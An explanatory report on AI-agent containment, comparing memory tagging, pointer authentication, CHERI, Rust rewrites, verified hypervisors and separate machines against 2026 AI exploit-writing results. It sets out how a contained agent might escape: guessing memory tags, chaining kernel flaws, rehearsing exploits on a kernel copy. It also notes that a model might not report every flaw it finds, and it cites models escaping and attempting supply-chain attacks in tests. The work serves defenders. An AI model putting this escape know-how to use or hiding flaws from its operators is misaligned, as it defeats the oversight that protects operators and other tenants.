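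Memory-safe hardware doesn't fully protect firmware. Some firmware runs on the main processor at startup, and on a CHERI machine this code begins with capabilities for all of memory. The hardware checks the code's memory accesses, but a logic error could cause the code to pass overly broad capabilities to the software that loads next. Other firmware runs on small processors inside disks, network cards and management chips, where the main processor's checks don't apply. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft Research developed for small embedded chips, could protect some of these processors, but only if manufacturers built it into them.

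### Denial of service

A trapped memory access can itself cause an outage. *Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"* describes a C program that writes one byte too many into a four-byte buffer. On an ordinary machine, it will probably appear to run correctly, but on a CHERI machine the operating system ends it. An operator who moves old software to CHERI may therefore see crashes from bugs that had never caused visible problems.

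An agent could also cause such a crash deliberately. If the host kernel crashes, other users may lose unsaved work, and any monitoring software on the same host stops along with the sandboxes. Investigators need logs stored on another machine to learn what happened.

After a crash, an operator has to choose between restoring service quickly and investigating first. An automatic restart is less risky with CHERI than with pointer authentication or memory tagging, because CHERI doesn't rely on a secret that the agent could guess. But it still lets the agent crash the machine again. If the machine stays off until someone investigates, a single bad memory access is enough to take it out of service. Restarting the machine without the suspect agent would avoid both problems, if the operator can tell which agent caused the crash.

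Many outages involve no invalid memory access. For example, the kernel vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues classified include resource leaks and hangs. An agent can also fill the disk or use up memory, and the operator has to prevent this with limits on each sandbox.

### Coverage by type of failure

The table assumes that software uses each feature properly, with synchronous tag checks and, on CHERI, revocation for user programs. "Made harder" means that an attack may still work, but only with luck, another flaw or a more suitable target. Pointer authentication makes memory errors harder to exploit only when the attacker has to change a signed pointer.

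| Failure | Pointer authentication | Memory tagging | CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the next object | Made harder | Stopped | Stopped |
| Use-after-free in a user program | Made harder | Made harder | Stopped once a new object takes the memory |
| Use-after-free in the kernel | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder |
| Overflow inside one object | Made harder | Untouched | Made harder, or stopped if software sets narrower bounds |
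| Wrong permission, policy or configuration | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched, though compartments can limit the damage from a faulty component |
| Speculative read beyond a program's capabilities | Untouched | Untouched | Stopped if the processor obeys the speculation contract |
| Speculative leak of a secret that trusted code may read | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Bit flip in ordinary data | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
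| Bit flip in a pointer | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder |
| Access by a device, or by firmware on another processor | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Deliberate crash or exhaustion of resources | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

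## Do AI models that find vulnerabilities change what this hardware is worth?

Turning a known flaw into a working exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. AI models can now often do it in hours, so defences that only slow an attacker down are becoming less useful. Memory tags and pointer authentication codes offer little protection if an agent can keep guessing, while CHERI's bounds check blocks an out-of-bounds access however many times the agent tries. But every kind of memory-safe hardware leaves some bugs uncovered, and an agent that searches faster is more likely to find one.

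### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, partly because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

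One test used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test program lacked the sandbox and other defences that surround the engine in a real browser, so the figures measure how well a model exploits a bug, not how easily it could take over someone's computer.

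Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The models made one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash from level 1 to level 5 (full control over which code runs next). Opus 4.6 and a related model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a low rate, but each run is cheap. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine. The run that found it cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000. One exploit, built from flaws that were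 already public, gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. Building it took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

### Results since May

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on two new academic benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of them, and the next best entry on the public scoreboard did so on two. ExploitGym contains 898 patched flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The totals rise to 226 and 36 when successes using a different flaw are included. Epoch AI, a research group that combines benchmark results into an index, also found that Mythos Preview was much better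 than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses in code.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by September, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version of that benchmark rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Models may do better on older flaws partly because people have published explanations of how to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos Preview referring to such explanations in a few cases.

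In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds simulated company networks and has models try to take them over without human help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these, in three of ten attempts. That network was small and weakly defended. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a much harder one, in which the designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest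 cyber test in five hours*, lists the figures:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An attacker can also break into a company network in many ways that involve no memory error, such as by exploiting badly chosen permissions. The result is therefore better evidence of how persistent and resourceful these models are than of how well they would do against memory-safe hardware.

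OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

Less capable attackers benefit too. Xint, which sells AI security testing, tested whether generally available models could find a serious V8 flaw that was not in their training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the models could not find the flaw in May, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September.

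Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) concludes that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain a model with strong hacking skills, although a hypervisor designed to expose very little code withstood the same test.

In the two exploit benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues describe only software defences, such as V8's sandbox and address randomisation, and ExploitGym's main results come from runs with these defences switched off. There is much less public evidence about AI models and memory-tagging hardware. The main case is the Mac exploit that Calif built with help from Mythos Preview.

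### Guessing a secret

An agent that has to guess a four-bit memory tag succeeds 1 time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. If it can try again after every failure, against a fresh random tag, the chance of at least one success in *k* guesses is:

1 − (15/16)^*k*

For 44 guesses, this is about 94%. Longer secrets hold out for longer:

| Guesses allowed | Memory tag (1 in 16) | 7-bit pointer code (1 in 128) | 15-bit pointer code (1 in 32,768) |
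|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 18% | 2.3% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 48% | 7.5% | 0.03% |
| 44 | 94% | 29% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 3% |

If an exploit needs two independent tags to match, the chance of success in 44 guesses falls to about 16%, and reaching 94% takes about 725 guesses.

AI has made exploits easier to write, so more attackers reach the point where the guess is the only remaining obstacle. Repeated guessing was already easy long before 2026, because a short script could run a finished exploit a thousand times with almost no effort.

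AI can also help an attacker avoid guessing. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw for which the publicly known exploits depended on luck. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. One of ExploitBench's creators had privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. An attacker may get only one attempt, so a reliable exploit is much more useful than one that usually crashes its target. If a model finds a leak that reveals the tag, as the TikTag attacks did, the odds in the table no longer apply, and there may be no crash to alert the operator.

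Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that cause "friction" from those that are "hard barriers", and expect defences that rely on friction to weaken considerably against attackers who use AI. They count address randomisation as a hard barrier. This is strange, because it depends on a secret, and in some of their own examples the model uses one flaw to learn the secret and another to do the damage. Whether a defence relies on a secret is a better guide than their distinction to how well it will hold up.

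The operator decides how many guesses an agent gets. If the operator turns off automatic restarts and suspends the agent at the first fault, its chance of success stays at 6.25%, however many attempts it could otherwise have made.

The rule also has to cover every copy of the agent. Suppose an operator runs 44 agents on separate machines, and all of them try to exploit the same bug. If each gets one guess, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 94%. To keep the chance at 6.25%, the operator has to pause all the agents after the first fault on any machine until somebody has found the cause. Even this fails if several agents guess at the same moment.

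### Checks that do not depend on luck

Against a deterministic check, such as CHERI's bounds check, an agent that repeats the same overflow a million times gains nothing.

After a blocked access, a capable agent would look for a different bug, or for a mistake in the software that sets up the hardware check. Researchers have found such mistakes without AI, for instance in a JavaScript engine's allocator and in CheriBSD's handling of freed memory. These are ordinary programming errors of a kind that AI models are good at finding.

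Searching for vulnerabilities has one advantage over guessing for the attacker, because a wrong guess causes a fault on the machine the agent is trying to escape, while a failed search may cause no fault anywhere. Most kernels and hypervisors that run agents in the cloud are open source, so an agent can search by reading their code indefinitely.

But defenders can, at least in principle, correct every capability that is too wide, and the check then does what its designers intended. They can also try to prove that no such capabilities remain, which should become easier now that AI models have begun to write proofs about software. A proof cannot improve the odds of a four-bit tag, because even a correct implementation lets 1 guess in 16 through.

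### Bugs outside the coverage

A more serious worry for every kind of hardware is that an agent needs only one bug that the hardware does not stop. Suppose it finds *n* usable bugs in the host kernel, and each has a chance *q* of being a kind the hardware misses. If the bugs are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Li and colleagues' kernel flaws give a rough value for *q*. If the kernel could revoke old pointers, CHERI would miss about 35% of the flaws that could help an agent escape. The kernel can't do this yet, so CHERI would currently miss about 70%. At 35%, an agent with five bugs has an 88% chance of having at least one that works, and an agent with ten has a 99% chance. Even if the hardware stopped 95% of bugs, an agent with 14 of them would have a slightly better than even chance.

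There are many bugs to find. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced that an automated system had confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let a user gain extra privileges. If these resembled Li and colleagues' sample, CHERI would have left about 330 of them usable even with revocation. The true number could be quite different, because that sample wasn't limited to flaws that give extra privileges.

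The FreeBSD flaw that CHERI later stopped in a test shows a gap in older defences. Carlini and colleagues report that none of the protections that would normally block such an overflow happened to apply to that code. They would have assumed from reading the source that nobody could exploit the flaw, and they learned otherwise only because the model tried.

AI may also shift attacks towards flaws that memory-safe hardware cannot detect. Logic errors used to be much harder to find automatically than memory errors, because they don't make the program do anything that a testing tool can recognise as forbidden. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code was supposed to do from what it actually did. The model found several ways to bypass login checks entirely, as well as a place where the Linux kernel deliberately gives out an address that randomisation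 is meant to hide.

The formula assumes that one bug is enough for an escape, which is often false. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview gained full control of a Linux machine by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. Hardware that stops any one of those flaws breaks the chain. If it has a 65% chance of stopping each flaw, a chain of three works only about 4% of the time. This may be part of why Apple's testers could not rebuild old exploit chains under MIE.

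When the hardware blocks one flaw, though, an agent can try another, which is easier when there are many to choose from. If a kernel has hundreds of flaws that the hardware doesn't block, some combination of them will probably work, but if it has only three or four, there may be no combination that does. The hardware's value therefore depends heavily on how many bugs other people have already removed.

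### Whether defenders can find the bugs first

Defenders can use the same models. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organisations before anyone else, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Several of these partners make or maintain the operating systems and hypervisors that agents run on. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to other security professionals through a programme with three levels of access.

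Finding bugs and writing fixes has become cheap. OpenAI's Linux project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each flaw it confirmed and wrote a patch for. Each patch helps everyone who installs it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the Linux project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

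Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a "tumultuous" transition. They compare language models to fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes. Security researchers once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but software projects now routinely use them to find bugs before release. Carlini and colleagues believe that developers will eventually use language models in the same way, to remove bugs before new code ships.

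The comparison with fuzzers is reasonable for memory errors. Both sides get a clear signal when they find one, because testing tools can detect the invalid access. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all were real.

The long-run prediction also depends on bugs running out. OpenAI found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so a kernel that today's best model has searched thoroughly may still contain flaws that next year's model will find. Developers also keep adding new code. However, Apple credited five separate researchers or teams with one of the two flaws in Calif's exploit. If independent searches keep finding the same bugs, few of that difficulty may be left.

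Maintainers fix vulnerabilities more slowly than AI models find them. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. A published fix can even help attackers for a while. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that the patch shows where the bug is, and many machines remain without it. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight exploits for flaws in the Windows kernel, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. Few organisations test and install an update that quickly.

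Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, thinks AI will favour attackers for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasoning. An attacker's tools can detect when an exploit has worked, and the attacker loses little if an attempt fails. A defender often cannot tell whether a measure has worked, and a mistake on a live system can cause the same outage as an attack. A person therefore has to approve each step, which slows defenders down. The argument is more convincing for installing patches than for finding bugs.

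Attacks have lagged behind the discovery of vulnerabilities. In early November, Martin reported that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in patches. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, though the agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. So far, attackers appear to be using AI mainly against organisations that have neglected basic security, and the newest exploit-writing skills have made little visible difference.

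In *AI has compressed the attack timeline*, Mike Eftimakis of the CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, draws a different conclusion from the same developments. He argues that attackers can now exploit a flaw faster than people can patch it, so patching can no longer be the main defence. He wants designers to assume that bugs exist and use hardware-enforced memory safety and compartments to limit what an attacker can do with each one.

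Eftimakis has an interest in the outcome, but he is right that hardware protection has an advantage during the patch gap, because CHERI stops an overflow even before anyone knows it exists. He goes too far in calling security by design the only strategy that scales, since CHERI would leave hundreds of kernel flaws that people could fix with AI.

Hardware memory safety and AI bug-finding work best together. Suppose a host kernel contains 100 usable bugs. Hardware that stops 65% of them leaves 35, and finding and fixing 90% leaves 10. Doing both would leave three or four if the two were independent, but they overlap somewhat, because AI is most reliable at finding memory errors, which are the bugs the hardware stops. If defenders eventually remove nearly all of those errors, the hardware will have fewer bugs to stop, so it is worth most during the transition that Carlini and colleagues describe.

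Hardware checks are also useful for containing an agent because a bounds check works the same way whether or not the agent is honest. The developer of a new model has the advantage of being able to use it to search its own hosts for vulnerabilities before anyone else has access to the model. But a developer that doubts the model's intentions enough to contain it also has reason to doubt that the model will report every flaw it finds.

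### An attacker who is already inside

A contained agent has an advantage over the outside attacker that most advice about AI and hacking assumes, because it can already run programs on the machine. Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal. Mythos Preview found many memory errors in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It succeeded repeatedly when it started as an ordinary user of the machine. An agent in a plain container is in much the same position as that user, unless its sandbox blocks the system calls it would need.

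An agent whose sandbox lets it install software may also be able to practise by running a copy of the host's kernel or hypervisor and testing exploits on it, where a crash alerts nobody. Practice can remove most sources of failure, but it cannot reveal the tags on the real host, which generates its own at random. An exploit that depended on guessing one tag would therefore still fail 15 times in 16, however well rehearsed it was.

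The operator of an agent, however, has powers that the victim of an ordinary attack lacks. A company attacked from abroad can block an address, but the attacker will return from another. An operator can cut off the agent's network access, freeze its virtual machine for inspection, or stop running the model. Trail of Bits recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible, monitoring them actively, limiting how long they can work and starting each task in a clean environment. Time limits need regular review because newer models can work faster. A four-hour limit would have prevented even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success against AISI's network, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but the model's median time was little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's.

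Synchronous memory tags and CHERI give monitoring something to detect by turning many failed attacks into immediate faults. Operators need to watch for memory faults in the host kernel, the hypervisor and programs such as QEMU, where they should be rare enough for a person to investigate each one. Crashes in a coding agent's own programs mean very little, because they happen constantly as it writes and tests software.

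Chismon's worry about automated defence is also less serious here. Wrongly shutting down a company's network can do as much damage as an attack, but wrongly suspending an agent usually only delays its task, which the operator can resume from a saved copy. An operator can therefore let software suspend agents automatically and have people decide when to restart them.

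## Could machines that run AI agents adopt this hardware, and what are the alternatives?

At the end of 2026, memory tagging is available in laptops and some Arm servers, but not in servers with Intel or AMD processors. CHERI is not yet available in any servers. Many cloud agents therefore run on hosts whose processors don't check accesses to individual objects, and their operators have to rely on better software or separate machines.

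### What is on sale

Memory tagging has spread furthest in personal devices. Google's Pixel 8, Apple's iPhone 17 and Macs with the M5 chip all have it. The Macs matter more for containment, because coding agents such as Claude Code run on their users' computers. An agent on an M5 Mac already runs on a kernel that uses memory tagging, although Calif's exploit showed that attackers can still take over such a kernel.

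The AmpereOne server range supports memory tagging. The Ampere machine that Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested has 192 cores, and they note that the standard Linux kernel has supported tagging since version 5.9, so an operator doesn't need a special operating system. However, the tags protect the host only if its kernel and hypervisor use them, and a customer who rents a sandbox usually has to trust the provider that they do.

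Intel and AMD have announced memory tagging but have not shipped it. *ChkTag* (Evangelista) describes a single specification for both companies' processors, which AMD lists as a milestone of their first year of joint work on standards. Intel now calls the feature Memory Tagging Technology. In July, *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (Mhassni, 2026) reported that the full specification would appear later in the year and that Intel had begun preparing Linux for it. Intel's platform security report lists the feature under "FUTURE" (Intel, 2026). None of these documents identifies a chip or a release date, and the announcement does not commit either company to a timetable (3DTested, *AMD and Intel celebrate first anniversary of x86 alliance*). Operators replace servers gradually, so many hosts would lack tagging for years after the first chips came out.

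Intel has shipped processors with control-flow protection since 2020. Mhassni describes a test of it against the same FreeBSD flaw that CHERI stopped, using experimental Intel patches that turned on a shadow stack inside the FreeBSD kernel. A published exploit worked with the protection off, but when it was on, the processor detected the first corrupted return address and stopped the attack. CHERI had blocked the overflow itself, whereas Intel's feature acted after the overflow had corrupted memory, so a data-only attack could have got past it. Most agent hosts don't have even this protection in the kernel. According to Mhassni, Linux uses the shadow stack only for ordinary programs and protects its own kernel only with a check on where indirect jumps land.

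CHERI is available at server-class speed only in Morello, a research prototype with four cores. In *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI*, Chisnall, who co-founded SCI Semiconductor to make CHERI processors, describes work on CHERIoT microcontrollers. These cannot host a coding agent, though they could run firmware inside a server. Chisnall also says that a CHERI standard for RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may use, is "in the final stages, hopefully". A finished standard would let several companies make compatible chips, but someone would still have to build one fast enough for a data centre.

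| Hardware | State at the end of 2026 | Agents it could help contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging in Pixel phones, iPhones and M5 Macs | Shipping | Coding agents on a user's own Mac |
| Tagging in AmpereOne servers | Shipping | Cloud agents, if the host software uses it |
| Tagging for Intel and AMD processors | Announced, no date | None yet |
| Intel's control-flow protection | Shipping | Cloud agents, but only against redirected execution |
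| CHERI in Morello | Research prototype | Agents in experiments |
| CHERI in microcontrollers | Specialised chips and designs | None directly |
| CHERI for RISC-V servers | Standard unfinished when Chisnall spoke | None yet |

### The cost in speed and memory

The database study by Meignan--Masson and colleagues gives the best side-by-side measurements of tagging and CHERI. They adapted six open-source database systems to tagging and tried to adapt the same six to CHERI. They compared each protected version with an unprotected one on the same machine, the Ampere server for tagging and a Morello board for CHERI.

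| System | Workload | Slowdown with tagging | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | Reading and updating single records | 1% | 5% |
| LevelDB | Reading and updating single records | 7% in memory, 1% from disk | 53% in memory, 48% from disk |
| MySQL | Order processing | 6% at most, usually 1% or less | Not ported |
| SQLite | Order processing | Too small to measure | Too small to measure |
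| DuckDB | Business analysis | Up to 5% on average | Only simple queries worked |
| LadyBugDB | Searching a social network | 9% to 14% | Negligible |

The study reports an overhead of 20% to 60% for CHERI, but of the four systems the researchers ported, only LevelDB falls in that range. The other three slowed by 5% or less. The 20% to 60% range better describes many of their tests of individual data structures than it does whole databases, which also spend time on work such as reading queries and writing logs.

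LevelDB does badly because it relies heavily on pointers, and a capability is twice as wide as an ordinary pointer. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast cache. Morello's fastest data cache has 64 kilobytes per core, enough for 8,192 ordinary pointers or 4,096 capabilities. A program that follows long chains of pointers therefore runs out of cache sooner and has to wait for slower memory. Numbers and text take up the same space as before, so SQLite and LadyBugDB, which find most of their data through integers, hardly slow down. The wider pointers also increased memory use by up to 66%, with Redis and LevelDB affected most.

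CHERI's worst result came from a lock-free queue that passes items between threads. Each operation has to update pointers in a single indivisible step, which is slow on Morello when the pointers are capabilities. With one pair of threads, the queue took up to 858% longer than the version without capabilities. With more threads competing for the queue, waiting made up a larger share of the time in both versions, and the overhead fell to 149%.

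Tagging leaves pointers at their usual size, and it mainly slows writes. Before the Ampere chip writes to a block, it has to fetch the block's existing tag. In one test of writes, this raised cache misses from 179 million to 468 million. Allocating large objects is also slower, because the allocator has to set a tag for every 16 bytes. One DuckDB query ran 55% slower, while the median slowdown for the others was 2%.

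The two columns of slowdowns are not directly comparable, since they come from very different machines. Morello is a first prototype, and its compiler has to switch off some standard optimisations, so a commercial CHERI chip might do better. But the CHERI figures don't include protection against use-after-free, because Morello Linux has no system for revoking old pointers, and adding one would slow the databases further.

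The researchers also ran small faulty programs 200 times each. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access, while tagging caught 89%. Tagging also caught 88% of use-after-free errors. Both tagging rates are somewhat below the 93.75% expected from random four-bit tags.

An agent's host may slow down less than these figures suggest. The operator needs to protect the host kernel and hypervisor from the agent, but doesn't need to protect the agent's own programs from their bugs. Both kinds of hardware can run unmodified programs, so the guest can stay as it is. If a machine spends 10% of its time in the host kernel and hypervisor, and CHERI makes that code 50% slower, the whole machine slows by about 5%. The study did not measure a kernel or a hypervisor, though. Kernels use many linked lists and lock-free queues, so a slowdown like LevelDB's is plausible for them.

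### The effort of porting

Software makers have to change very little code for tagging and not much more for CHERI, at least in the programs that Meignan--Masson and colleagues managed to port. Redis, which has 281,000 lines of code, needed 61 added lines for tagging and 140 for CHERI. SQLite, which has 404,000, needed 15 for tagging and 35 for CHERI.

The difficult cases are programs that use pointers in unusual ways. Redis treats the strings on its command line as one continuous block of memory and writes across all of them, which CHERI forbids because each string's pointer allows access only to that string. DuckDB stores random numbers in the unused upper bits of its pointers, where tagging keeps its tags, so the researchers had to move the numbers elsewhere.

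The bigger obstacle to adopting CHERI is third-party code, because a program in which every pointer is a capability can link only to libraries compiled the same way. The researchers could not port MySQL because they found no such version of OpenSSL, the encryption library it depends on. Programs that use memory tagging can still link to existing libraries.

Chisnall is more optimistic. He says a very small university team ported a complete desktop system, with about 100 million lines of C and C++, to CheriBSD. He estimates that rewriting that much code in a safe language would cost at least tens of billions of dollars. He has a commercial interest in CHERI, but the desktop exists, and it shows that large amounts of ordinary C can run on capabilities. The database team probably had more trouble partly because it used Morello Linux and a different C library.

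Lines of code are also a poor measure of whether a port is safe. To keep their SQLite port small, Meignan--Masson and colleagues let its allocator return pointers that cover both the object and the allocator's own records. A bug could then corrupt those records without the bounds check catching it. Anyone porting a host kernel under time pressure would be tempted to take the same shortcut.

### Rewriting the software instead

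If developers rewrote the host's software in a memory-safe language such as Rust, the hardware would have far fewer errors to catch. In his 2026 slides, Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, gives "2060?" as the date when the software industry will finish moving to memory safety, or "2035?" if AI makes software work 10 to 100 times faster. He shows no calculation for either date, so they are best read as guesses. A tenfold speed-up of the entire job would finish it by about 2030, so he seems to expect parts of it to stay slow.

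Rebert thinks that if AI progress levels off, organisations like Google can fix their own code but will still depend on a huge amount of C and C++ that they don't control, and that CHERI could add bounds checks to that code. If AI makes a "great rewrite" possible, he still sees a use for CHERI in operating systems and firmware, in language runtimes such as V8, and in programs that mix safe and unsafe languages. Writing a runtime like V8 in a safe language wouldn't make the machine code it generates safe.

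A cheaper option is to keep the C code and add checks in software, as the Fil-C compiler does to make C programs memory-safe. Rebert's slides quote one programmer's estimate that Fil-C programs use one to four times as many processor cycles, and another's that they use three to six times as much memory. CHERI's worst full-system overhead in the database study was much lower than the upper end of either estimate.

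Hypervisors are small enough that developers have written some in memory-safe languages. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a memory error in one of these. They did not name the product because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw. The error let a malicious virtual machine write out of bounds in the memory of the host program that runs it. An attacker could easily have used this to crash the host program, and perhaps as one step towards an escape, but Mythos Preview did not manage to build a working exploit.

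The flaw was in an operation marked as unsafe. Rust's compiler normally rejects code that it cannot show to be memory-safe, but a programmer can mark a passage "unsafe" and use raw pointers there, taking responsibility for their correctness. Java and Python have similar mechanisms. A hypervisor needs them because it has to set up the guest's memory and exchange data with devices at particular addresses, and a compiler cannot determine which addresses are correct.

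The case is a limited setback for memory-safe languages. In these languages, a memory error can start only in a few marked passages rather than anywhere in the program, and people and AI models can examine those passages closely. Mythos Preview failed to exploit the error, which is also mildly encouraging, though a stronger model might succeed.

On the day Carlini and colleagues published, AWS announced a fix for a similar flaw in Firecracker, the program it developed to run microVMs. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) credits Anthropic with reporting the flaw, an out-of-bounds write that an administrator inside the virtual machine could trigger. Agents often have administrator rights inside their microVMs, so an agent could have met that requirement. However, the flaw was in an optional feature that is off by default, running code on the host required further conditions, and no AWS service was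 affected. Neither AWS nor Carlini and colleagues say whether the two flaws are the same.

### Small hypervisors

Firecracker is a smaller hypervisor than QEMU and emulates only a handful of devices, so it has no equivalent of the floppy-disk code behind the VENOM vulnerability. Operators who switch to it no longer have to trust QEMU's decades of accumulated device code.

However, the host kernel stays in the trusted computing base because Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel, a cloud company that runs AI agents' code in Firecracker, confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM after a researcher said he had used it to take over a host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes a host kernel bug that let researchers escape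 from Firecracker. Rewriting Firecracker would not have fixed either bug, because both were in the kernel.

Memory tags in the host kernel could help here if the flaws were memory errors, but these two reports don't establish that they were. Operators with AmpereOne servers could turn tags on now. Those with Intel or AMD servers have to reduce what the guest can reach by leaving out devices and optional features, and install kernel fixes quickly.

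### Verified kernels and hypervisors

Proving a layer correct can rule out mistakes that testing would miss, including logic errors that memory-safe hardware cannot detect. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel with roughly 10,000 lines of C, compared with about 40 million lines in the Linux kernel. In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code meets its specification, which also rules out buffer overflows and use-after-free errors in that code.

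seL4 is smaller than Linux largely because drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs. When seL4 hosts virtual machines, the software that imitates their devices also runs outside the kernel, typically as a separate program for each machine. An agent that broke out of its guest and took over that program would still have to get past the verified kernel, whereas on an ordinary Linux host the next barrier would be the larger Linux kernel.

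The original proof of seL4 took years of specialist work and covered a single processor core, while cloud servers have dozens. It also assumed that the processor, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written assembly code were correct, and it did not cover timing leaks. An operator who moved from Linux to seL4 would also have to replace many drivers and management tools.

Cloud providers can avoid some of that disruption by verifying only the part of a hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart. Researchers at Columbia University did this for KVM in 2021. They moved control over memory and processor state into a core of a few thousand lines and proved that the core protects each virtual machine's data without relying on the rest of Linux. Amazon announced a similar layer, the Nitro Isolation Engine, in December 2025 for its Graviton5 servers. The server still needs the unverified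 code to keep running, so a virtual machine that crashes that code can take the others down.

Verified layers suit agents because they are small and change slowly, and AI has made proofs much easier to write. Whether a layer contains an agent depends on what its makers proved. A proof that each guest's memory stays private doesn't necessarily show that the host's network credentials are safe, and those might be more useful to an escaped agent.

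### Separate machines

Chisnall argues that computer designers already know how to isolate workloads and that processors are cheap, so the cheapest way to isolate two of them fully is to run them on different computers. For an agent, this removes the shared kernel, hypervisor, caches and memory chips from the trusted computing base all at once. The agent can take over its own machine completely without gaining any direct access to another. Spectre leaks between tenants and Rowhammer flips in a neighbour's memory also become impossible, since no neighbour shares the hardware. (Guillotine applies a similar idea within one machine by giving the hypervisor its own cores.)

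As Chisnall says, the difficulty starts when the two workloads have to communicate. A coding agent needs to download packages, receive instructions and return its work. Each of these passes through a service on another machine, and that service reads data the agent controls and may contain a memory error. In OpenAI's July incident, the models got out through a flaw in a service that supplied software packages. Giving each model its own computer would not have prevented that step.

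Separate hardware also has to be clean before the next agent uses it. An agent with full control of a machine may be able to alter the firmware, and the change survives when the operator erases the disk. A virtual machine is easier to discard because its firmware is a file on the host.

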